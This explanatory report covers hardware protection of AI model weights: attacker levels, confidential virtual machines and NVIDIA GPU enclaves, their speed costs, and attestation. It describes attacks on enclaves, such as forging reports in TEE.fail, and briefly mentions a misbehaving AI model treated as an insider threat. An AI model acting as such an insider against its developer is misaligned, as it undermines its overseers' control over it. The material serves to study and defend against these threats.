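# Hardware Security and Staff Vetting for High-Security AI Computing

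## What high-security AI computing protects, and from whom

High-security AI computing means training and running AI models in data centres so that a capable attacker cannot steal them, spy on them or tamper with them, even with help from an insider. An AI data centre is a building full of servers. Each server, or host, has an ordinary processor, operating software and several accelerators, which are the chips (such as GPUs and TPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI. The company that made the model often rents the servers from a cloud company, which may in turn rent the building, so employees of several firms could get access to the same model. Defenders secure the chips so that fewer people can read what runs on them, and vet the people who get near them.

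### The assets

The best-known asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also want to protect their training data and research code, users' prompts, and the model's outputs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes inputs and outputs because an attacker who can alter the inputs can plant hidden behaviour in a model, and one who collects enough outputs can train an imitation.

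Research code matters for the ideas in it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. A thief with the chips and engineers to use a stolen method can improve every model they train afterwards. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to leak in a casual conversation.

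High-security AI computing also protects the correct running of the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the poisoning of training runs and attacks on hardware alongside theft. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that sabotage would remain a danger even if a rival country had caught up and had no reason to steal, because slow, covert damage to a training run is hard to detect and could set a developer far back.

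Weights get most of the attention because they are small files that are very expensive to produce. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights take up a few terabytes and fit on a handful of ordinary disks. Running the finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense, and can also remove the safety training and use the model unmonitored.

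The size of model weights helps the defender a little. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on by word of mouth, and that it is difficult to move that much data out of a building unnoticed. Size doesn't protect a clever training method, which someone can memorise, describe to others and easily take out of the building unnoticed.

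### What encryption covers

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long random number, so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. Encryption at rest protects data on a disk, so a person who steals the disk can't read the data without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data moving along a cable. Both are routine, and RAND expects them of any company that follows ordinary good practice.

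Weights are hard to protect while a model is running because the accelerator needs them unencrypted. To produce each word, it multiplies them by numbers derived from the prompt. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in the accelerator's memory for as long as the model is in use, and on an ordinary server anyone who controls the host can access them. Encryption in use, usually called confidential computing, is meant to prevent this by running the model inside an enclave, a region of the chip's computation and memory that the host's software and administrators cannot read or alter. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND still judged it not ready for production.

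Encryption also makes the secret much smaller, because the key is now what must be kept secret. A typical modern key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper. If an attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the difficulty of copying terabytes of data no longer protects them, and the defence depends entirely on who can obtain the key.

### Five levels of attacker

The field usually rates security on a scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attack with the same number.

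| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
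| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The insider in the third row, a person who misuses authorised access, doesn't fit the columns well, since a disgruntled researcher has nothing like $1 million or ten colleagues. RAND put insiders there because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate. The higher classes can use insiders too, since each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and a state can do all three. The leading states can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind.

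RAND wrote that a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most of the attackers it is designed for, but was more cautious about SL5, the top level, for which one "could plausibly" make the same claim. It added that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The whole scale rests on expert judgement, mainly interviews with 32 specialists, who disagreed much more about the highest levels than the lowest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

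The SL5 Standard tries to specify how to build for the top row. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft assumes the same attacker as RAND, with about 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion and the standing infrastructure of a state. It starts with measures such as secure buildings and new chip features because they take the longest to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research itself. They also count a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, though the draft has no measures specific to it.

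### Where AI companies and data centres stand

No AI company publishes an audited security level, so the public figures are estimates. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some others well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, places the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures at Anthropic, such as letting only pre-approved programs run. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its weight security was built to stop non-state attackers, which fits both estimates. The company has since become more ambitious, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and now recommends that the industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

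If the SL3 estimate is about right, these companies are prepared for an attacker with $1 million but should worry about one with $1 billion.

Physical security at AI data centres may be weaker than software security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a year of research by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, including more than 100 interviews. In November 2024 the Harris brothers toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom judged that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." In the brothers' summary, an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of service for over six months. Cheap add-ons would block the simplest versions of the attack.

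They also found that many critical parts come mostly or only from China, and that some have waiting lists of several years. One weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small chip on the server's main board that monitors temperature and power. It works even when the server is off, and it can read the server's firmware, the software stored in a device's chips that starts it up and controls it. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these controllers. No consistent framework for data centre security existed, and operators mostly did what their customers' contracts required. IAPS likewise found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres.

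Outsiders cannot check the estimate for the $20,000 attack, because nobody carried it out and redactions hide both the component and the method. The claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company relies on unnamed insiders. The brothers told TIME that they had learned of one actual theft of intellectual property from an AI data centre and one attempt to disable another. OpenAI replied that the weaknesses they attributed to it appeared to be outdated. The supply chain findings are easier to check and seem more reliable.

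Keeping data secret does not protect against this kind of attack, because a wrecked component takes the model offline even if nobody can read the weights.

### Who can reach what

A state with $1 billion can break in over the network, but it can also look for a person who is already inside. The people around an AI model differ a great deal in what they can touch:

- A cloud administrator runs the hosts from a distance. On an ordinary server they can read memory, copy disks and change the software that loads, without ever visiting the building.
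- A rack technician replaces disks, cables and accelerators by hand. They may have no password at all, but they can remove a disk or plug something in. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.
- A vendor's field engineer comes from the maker of the servers or the cooling system with spare parts, diagnostic tools and sometimes new firmware. The data centre's own managers may know very little about them.
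- A building contractor works on walls, power and cable routes, often before the machines arrive and before anyone guards the site closely.
- A guard can open most doors, at night and with few witnesses, but has no business logging in to anything.
- An AI company engineer may work in another city. Their job is to run code on the weights, so they have permission to do what an outside attacker would have to break in to do.
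- A holder of keys controls the keys that decrypt the weights or approve new software. There may be only a few such people, and they need not touch a machine to do great harm.

Most of these people have no permission to see the weights, but the technician still stands next to the machine processing them. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

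### What has to be trusted

Computers can use hashes and digital signatures to check that a file is genuine and unaltered. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature also shows who signed the file. The signer signs the hash with a private key that nobody else knows, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and the file unaltered. A chip maker can build its public key into a chip, which then rejects any firmware without a valid signature. This stops a technician from installing a doctored update, but anyone who holds the private key can make the chip accept any firmware.

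A protection's trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary server, it includes the processor, the accelerators, the operating system, the cloud company's administration tools, the management controller and the firmware in each of them. A defender also has to trust every person who can change any of these. An enclave is meant to shrink the base so that most of those people can no longer expose the weights. The cloud administrator, for example, can still switch the server off but can no longer read the weights.

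Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 hardware in which data arrives encrypted and only the accelerator can decrypt it, then encrypts it again before the host can touch it. They concede that current commercial chips fall short of this and that the makers do not claim to resist physical attacks, so rack technicians and field engineers remain a risk. The AI company's engineers also remain a risk, however good the chip is, because an enclave runs whatever code its authorised users load. So do the people who hold the keys. Vetting has to cover all these people, through checks on their history, ties and conduct before and during their access. A security clearance is the government version of this vetting. Cloud administrators, whom a working enclave keeps out, become a risk again when somebody finds a way to break it.

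## How enclaves hide a running model from the machine's operator

Cloud companies mostly rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. One server can run many of them. A program called the hypervisor starts them, divides the processor and memory among them, and connects them to disks, networks and accelerators. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and any administrator who controls it can read and change anything in a virtual machine's memory. Cloud companies have usually dealt with this through background checks, access audits and separate networks. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that these measures do not change the administrator's technical access.

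A confidential virtual machine removes most of that access. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and detects tampering with that memory. This kind of enclave suits AI services because it can hold a whole operating system and run existing software unchanged. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Neither was enough for AI by itself, because the weights have to leave the processor for the accelerator. NVIDIA therefore built a confidential mode into its GPUs that works with TDX or SEV-SNP.

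### One request, step by step

Suppose an AI company runs its model on a rented server with an NVIDIA GPU, and a curious administrator at the cloud company watches from the host.

1. The AI company encrypts the weights and copies them to the server's disk. The administrator sees a very large file of scrambled data, and can guess the size of the model from it.
2. The virtual machine sends the AI company's key server a signed statement of the hardware and software it is running on (attestation), and the server replies with the key to the weights. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, built a small example of this with TDX and no GPU. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends out the public one, which the server uses to encrypt its reply. The administrator sees two computers exchanging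 messages they cannot read.
3. The virtual machine decrypts the weights. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data again.
4. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with a different key, which it shares with the GPU, and places them in an area of memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches and decrypts them. The administrator can read this area too, but finds only encrypted data, and learns how much moved and when.
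5. A user's prompt arrives over the internet, encrypted in the same way as traffic to a bank's website. The virtual machine decrypts it, turns it into numbers and passes them to the GPU by the same route as the weights. The administrator sees where the message came from and roughly how long it is.
6. The GPU computes the answer. The administrator can see that the GPU is busy, how hot it is and how much power it draws.
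7. The GPU encrypts the answer and returns it to the virtual machine, which encrypts it again for the user. The administrator sees roughly how long the answer is and how long it took.

When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can reach that memory again. Throughout, the weights are unencrypted only inside the processor chip and the GPU.

### How the processor protects memory

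Both TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt each virtual machine's memory with its own key, using an encryption engine in the memory controller, the part of the processor that handles all traffic to and from the memory chips. In AMD's design, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates each key at random, so even virtual machines that start from identical software get different keys. It loads the key into the memory controller by a route that the hypervisor cannot reach. The main processor also encrypts the contents of its registers, the small stores for the data it is working on, whenever it pauses a virtual machine and hands control to the hypervisor.

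Encryption alone would not stop a malicious administrator from tampering with memory, because the hypervisor decides which physical memory each virtual machine uses. The administrator could copy an encrypted block of memory and put it back later without reading it. The virtual machine would decrypt the old block and carry on, perhaps with an outdated list of authorised users. Earlier versions of AMD's SEV had this weakness. SEV-SNP fixes it with the Reverse Map Table, which records which virtual machine owns each block of physical memory and where the block belongs. The hardware checks the table when software accesses memory, and raises an exception that the virtual machine can catch if the hypervisor has swapped or moved anything.

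Intel enforces the equivalent rules in software, through a program called the TDX Module. It runs in a specially protected mode of the processor, between the hypervisor and the virtual machines. To give a virtual machine more memory, for example, the hypervisor has to send a request to the module, which rejects it if it breaks the rules. AMD has no such program. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), one of whom works for AMD, describe its approach in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* as spreading enforcement across the hardware, with the secure processor checking the hypervisor's commands. But the secure processor runs its own firmware, which also has to be free of mistakes, so the two approaches differ less than this description suggests. The paper also reports that Google's security review of TDX listed 81 possible avenues of attack and confirmed 10 flaws.

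The administrator sees much the same thing under either system. One difference was that on older AMD processors the hypervisor could read the encrypted memory, where the same value at the same address always produced the same encrypted result. An administrator could therefore notice when a value changed back to an earlier one, and sometimes work out what the program was doing. Newer AMD processors can hide the encrypted data too, if the operator has switched this feature on.

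SEV-SNP's designers assumed that the hypervisor is hostile but that nobody physically attacks the running machine. The customer therefore distrusts the company that runs the hypervisor but has to trust the company that keeps the hardware. Asad and colleagues note that this is odd, because they are usually the same company.

### What NVIDIA's confidential mode adds

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation of GPUs (H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (B200 and B300) and Rubin. It has published only an outline of how the mode works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the rest for the H100 by reading patents, studying the open parts of NVIDIA's software and recording traffic between the processor and the GPU.

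When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it agrees on a secret with a security processor on the GPU. Each side picks a random number, sends the other a value calculated from it, and combines the value it receives with its own number. Both arrive at the same secret, but somebody who recorded both messages could not calculate it. They then use the secret to derive session keys, which last only until the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, with separate ones for commands, error reports and data travelling in each direction.

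Every encrypted message also carries a tag that shows whether anyone has altered it. Both sides count the messages and mix the count into the encryption, so a message that someone records and resends fails the check. The count also makes two identical messages look completely different to anyone watching the link, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

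The shared memory in step 4 is called a bounce buffer. The processor doesn't allow devices to read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data has to be copied through the buffer. Blackwell GPUs can in principle do without it by using TDISP, a newer standard that lets a virtual machine admit a GPU directly into its enclave and encrypts the link between them, but the processor has to support TDISP too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (June 2026), Asad and Grunseid still described TDISP as a future feature on their server.

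The GPU also has a firewall. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the GPU's memory and its registers (thousands of small settings and status values) directly from the host. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read every address in the H100's register space. Of roughly 4 million addresses, about 8% returned a value with the confidential mode off, and 1,042 still did with it on. NVIDIA hasn't published what all of these do, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain why they need to stay open. According to the white paper, the GPU also turns off its debugging port and detailed performance counters, and gives the server's management controller only basic information about the card's health.

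A large model needs several GPUs, which constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast links between GPUs. Hopper can put eight GPUs in one enclave, but it doesn't encrypt the data on the links between them. Blackwell does, also for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Rubin generation extends the enclave to a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Some information still gets out. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 and the driver encrypt the contents of their commands to each other but leave most of the labels and counters around them readable. An administrator can use these to follow when commands start and finish, and can alter them to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time a transfer takes also reveals something about its size. None of this reveals the weights. Gu and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the labels too.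 They could not assess the route that AI programs themselves use to send work to the GPU, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source.

### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Descriptions of the confidential mode often give the impression that the GPU encrypts its own memory, as the processor does. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory. NVIDIA's white paper refers ambiguously to keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories".

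Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext in the H100 GPU's memory while it works, and that a firewall keeps the host out. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest the same is true of Blackwell. The traffic they list as encrypted consists of data copies between processor and GPU, commands, and the links between GPUs, and they found that the GPU's use of its own memory was no slower than normal.

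NVIDIA leaves the H100's memory traffic unencrypted, probably because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip, where the wires between them are very hard to reach. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell model for smaller servers, has ordinary memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them. For Rubin, the company promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean either blocking access or encrypting the data.

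A fence is enough against an administrator, who can reach the memory only through software, but it doesn't stop someone who opens the package and reads the memory directly. Gu and colleagues consider this technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but an SL5-type attacker with $1 billion could afford to ruin many GPUs while practising. NVIDIA excludes such "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its confidential mode is meant to withstand. It was less careful in its 2023 marketing piece *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, which promised protection "even from someone with physical access to the deployment infrastructure". The white paper promises only that a device clipped onto the outside connections cannot read the data.

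### How much slower it is

NVIDIA says its confidential mode runs at up to 98% of normal speed, which is near the top of the range reported in its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The company tested one model at fourteen settings, and the loss was 2% or less in only two of them. The largest loss, 7.5%, is still small.

Asad and Grunseid ran a more varied set of tests on a server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may not be neutral, and they measured speed without checking whether the protection holds. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested the older H200 and found much larger losses in speed. The loss depends heavily on how many requests the GPU handles at once, known as the batch size or concurrency.

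| Measured by | Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
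| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 63% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 35% |

The GPU still does its arithmetic at normal speed in confidential mode. Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication, beginning with the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that a command takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. These delays add up because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in one of their tests each round took about 185 commands. The extra 12 microseconds per command added 2.28 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.51.

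Programmers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it on a single instruction. In a simplified test, this cut the time for a round in confidential mode from 2.4 times normal to 1.04 times normal. A larger batch also helps, because the same commands then serve more users.

The losses of 34% to 39% came instead from the GPU waiting for data to be copied. Normally it starts on the next token while the last one is still on its way to the processor, but in confidential mode the standard version of the software waited for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid largely solved this by moving the copying to a separate process. NVIDIA used similar changes for its own tests, so the two sets of low figures are not entirely independent. They do agree, and a loss of a few per cent seems realistic for a well-prepared service on Blackwell. A company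 that switched the mode on in mid-2026 without such changes could have lost a third of its capacity. The H200 figures are probably so bad because the model is small, which makes each round short and the fixed overhead relatively large.

Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it reduced the speed of the links by 10% to 18%. When a model's calculations are split across eight GPUs, the GPUs exchange results at every layer, and they exchange the most while processing the prompt. A service that gives short answers therefore loses more performance. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% to 4% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the output.

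Loading a model is also slow, because everything has to go through the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second in one test, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 would take about 52 seconds instead of under four. The model only has to be loaded once, since the weights then stay on the GPU.

### Large training runs and other accelerators

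GPUs exchange much more data when training a model than when using it to answer questions. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential training on a single server with eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer for two models of about 40 billion parameters, and 24% longer when one of them was trained in a less precise number format that normally saves time. A developer might accept slowdowns of this size.

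NVIDIA's confidential mode slows training further when it needs more than one server, and the largest runs use thousands. Normally a network card reads data directly from a GPU's memory and sends it to a GPU in another server. Confidential mode blocks this because the network card is outside the enclave. The data has to go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor and then to the other GPU, through the slow bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the delay, but it would come on top of the 11% to 13% and recur at every exchange between servers. They expect TDISP to remove the detour once GPUs, network cards and processors all support it.

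For now, confidential mode is practical for running a finished model and for training or adapting a fairly small one. Running the largest models could be difficult, because eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total and the weights of a leading model can take up more. Rubin's 72-GPU enclave would remove this limit on running models, but the largest training runs need many racks.

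NVIDIA's mode is also the one outsiders have examined most. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own clouds, so the company that promises to keep its staff out also built the chip. Google announced in November 2025 that it would process some private requests from phones on its TPUs, inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Amazon's Trainium servers use its Nitro system, in which dedicated hardware takes over the hypervisor's work. Amazon says that no employee can log in to the host. That promise depends on how Amazon built and runs the host, whereas NVIDIA's mode is meant to work on a host that the customer distrusts.

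AMD sells both processors and accelerators. Its processors can host NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Weerasena and colleagues mention SEV-TIO, an extension that protects traffic between an SEV virtual machine and its devices. A customer would still need an accelerator that supports it.

### Removing the host processor from the enclave

A confidential GPU is only as safe as the virtual machine it is attached to, because the virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU does, holds the session keys and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who gets into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's processor could therefore expose weights on an NVIDIA chip even if the chip itself has no flaw.

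The SL5 Standard objects that Blackwell leaves the weights exposed if an attacker breaks the host processor's enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, in addition to encryption that only the accelerator can undo. This would remove Intel or AMD, and a great deal of complicated software, from the trusted computing base.

In 2024, Dhar and colleagues at Huawei published Ascend-CC, a design of this kind for the company's Ascend accelerators. The model's owner encrypts both the weights and the small programs that carry out the model's calculations. The host stores these files and passes them on, but only the accelerator can decrypt them. Before the accelerator decrypts them, the host hands over a region of the accelerator's memory, and the accelerator then blocks the host from reading or changing that region. The accelerator also checks that the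 tasks it receives are the ones the owner approved, because a malicious host could otherwise order it to run a program that copies the weights out. Dhar and colleagues reported little loss of speed on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

The drawback is that the host can no longer do work that requires readable data. In an ordinary service, the virtual machine decrypts prompts, turns text into numbers and checks requests for misuse. If the host handles only encrypted data, the user's device, the accelerator or another trusted machine has to do these jobs.

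Academics have proposed GPU enclaves since at least 2018, when a design called Graviton changed the part of a GPU that processes commands. Its inventors could test it only in simulation, because NVIDIA's chips are closed. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have had more freedom with other types of accelerator. Only the manufacturer can make this kind of change to the chips that most AI companies use.

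### What the operator can still learn

Enclaves do not hide a model's answers from the people who receive them, so a customer, or an administrator who has an account with the service, can still collect enough answers to train an imitation.

The operator can also see when requests come in, how long they are and how hard the GPUs work on them. This could show that a company has started a large new project, or that one customer uses the service mostly at night. Padding messages to a fixed length and sending them at fixed times would hide more of this information but waste capacity. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not claim to stop the operator from switching the server off.

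The approved program is a bigger worry, because an enclave protects a program from outside access but doesn't check it for flaws. If the program writes users' prompts to an unencrypted log, the administrator can read them. If it has a bug that lets a specially written request take control of it, an attacker can send that request over the internet like any other user, and the enclave's memory encryption won't stop the attack. Attestation would still succeed in both cases, because the program is the one the company approved.

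Ordinary management tools can create a similar weakness. Many companies use Kubernetes to start and supervise programs across their servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine, with full access to its data, because the processor treats the administrator as a legitimate user. Their solution is to check the AI application separately, give the key only to that application, and disable the functions that would let anyone else in the virtual machine copy the application's memory. They measured no noticeable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

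## How a chip proves what it is running

Attestation lets an AI company's key server check a remote machine before sending it the key to the model weights. Without this check, an administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine, claim that it was a confidential one and collect the key. Attestation also detects when an administrator starts a real confidential virtual machine with altered software inside.

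### A key built into the chip

Attestation depends on a secret that the manufacturer stores in each chip by permanently setting tiny fuses. The chip derives a private signing key from this secret, which no software can read. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed file stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's processors derive the signing key from both the secret and the firmware's version numbers. A processor with outdated firmware therefore signs with a different key, and the certificate for that key lists the old version. The calculation can't be reversed, so someone who learns the key for one version can't work out the key for another.

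Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a chip used for attestation must protect a private key, and that anyone who extracts the key can forge reports. A chip that only checks firmware signatures doesn't need to store a secret.

### Measuring the software

Most machines start up in stages. A small program in read-only memory runs first, and it hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The machine combines all these hashes into one running value:

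new = H(old || next component)

H is the hash function, and || joins the two inputs end to end. Software can extend the running value but cannot set it to a chosen number. Doctored firmware can therefore record false hashes for whatever loads after it, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the previous program has already recorded.

In AMD's confidential virtual machines, the secure processor does all the hashing, one small block of memory at a time. Each step also includes the block's address and permissions, so loading the same code in a different order or place gives a different result.

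Real hash values are too long to work out by hand (AMD's have 96 digits and letters), but a toy version shows the principle. Suppose each file is a three-digit number. To add a file, the machine multiplies the old hash value by 31, adds the file's number and keeps the last three digits. Now suppose an attacker changes one character of the firmware, which changes its number from 214 to 215.

| Loaded | Original file | Running value | File after the attack | Running value |
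|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 214 | 214 | 215 | 215 |
| Operating system | 530 | 164 | 530 | 195 |
| AI program | 377 | 461 | 377 | 422 |

The key server has 461 on its approved list. The altered machine reports 422, so the server doesn't send the key, and the weights stay encrypted on the disk. This check works without anyone having to find the change or understand what it did.

An attacker could cheat this toy version by replacing the AI program with a file numbered 416, which brings the final value back to 461. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a file.

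### From challenge to key

On an AMD processor, the exchange with the key server goes roughly like this:

1. The key server sends the virtual machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys and asks the secure processor for a report. The report has 64 bytes of space for the virtual machine's own data, which is enough for a hash of the random number and the new public key.
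3. The secure processor fills in the final running value, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is off. It signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long.
4. The key server checks the certificates. AMD's root key signs a key for each family of processors, and that key signs the certificate of the individual chip. The server also checks that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate.
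5. The server checks the signature on the report, the random number and the public key, and compares the other contents with its approved values.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

The random number stops an administrator from recording a good report, starting an altered machine the next day and sending the old report again. The signature has to cover the public key because the administrator could otherwise forward a genuine report with their own public key, and the server would encrypt the key to the weights in a form the administrator could decrypt.

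In their example, Bartock and colleagues divide the server's work among three components. A service run by Intel checks the report, a key broker compares the result with the owner's policy, and the key store behind the broker applies its own policy, so a mistake in one policy is not enough to release the key.

AMD also lets the owner sign the expected value in advance. The secure processor then refuses to start a virtual machine with any other value. Without this option, an altered machine still runs but never gets the key.

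NVIDIA's GPUs sign reports in a similar way, with a chain of five certificates. A verifier checks each measurement of the GPU's firmware and driver against what Gu and colleagues call a golden list. If every measurement matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

### Tying the processor to its GPU

The processor's report describes the virtual machine but not the GPU, which has its own report. Intel acknowledges that this is awkward for customers, who have to collect evidence from two services to check one server. It is also a security problem, because both reports can be genuine and still come from different servers.

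NVIDIA's report doesn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU is working for, so an attacker can "borrow" a valid report from their own GPU and present it as the report for an unprotected one. The researchers behind an attack called TEE.fail exploited this weakness, according to the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. They had extracted a processor's signing key, so they could also forge the processor's report. Users would believe that an enclave protected their chats with an AI model while the operator could read everything.

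The usual remedy is to put one report inside the other. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine gets the GPU's report and places it in the user-data field of its own report, so the processor's signature covers both. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) also includes the setup of the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU, which shows that the GPU that produced the report is the one that receives the data. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of a common format for such combined results on Microsoft's cloud, and Intel offers a combined check for servers with H100 or B200 GPUs.

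A combined report is only as reliable as the processor's part of it, because the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and passes it on. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can put any GPU report inside it. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes servers, therefore calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor".

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would end this dependence on the processor by requiring accelerators to authenticate each other before they exchange data, "without host-mediated trust". Each accelerator would have an identity key from the factory, in storage that the host cannot read, and would sign its own boot measurements. A compromised host could then no longer add an accelerator with altered firmware to a training run on thousands of chips and have the others send it weights.

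The draft doesn't specify how the chips should do this. Presumably each would have to check the other's certificates and keep an up-to-date list of approved firmware, without relying on the host for either. Thiergart and colleagues also want the checks to continue while the accelerators are running, with a log that shows any tampering.

### Who has to be trusted

With attestation, a customer has to trust a smaller group of people, most of whom work outside the cloud company, instead of the company's administrators.

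| Who | What they control | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's manufacturer | The design, the firmware and the built-in secrets | A flaw or back door exposes the weights on a chip that passes every check |
| People with access to the manufacturer's signing keys | Which chips count as genuine | They certify a fake chip |
| Whoever runs the verifier | The checks themselves | They skip one and accept an old report or a revoked chip |
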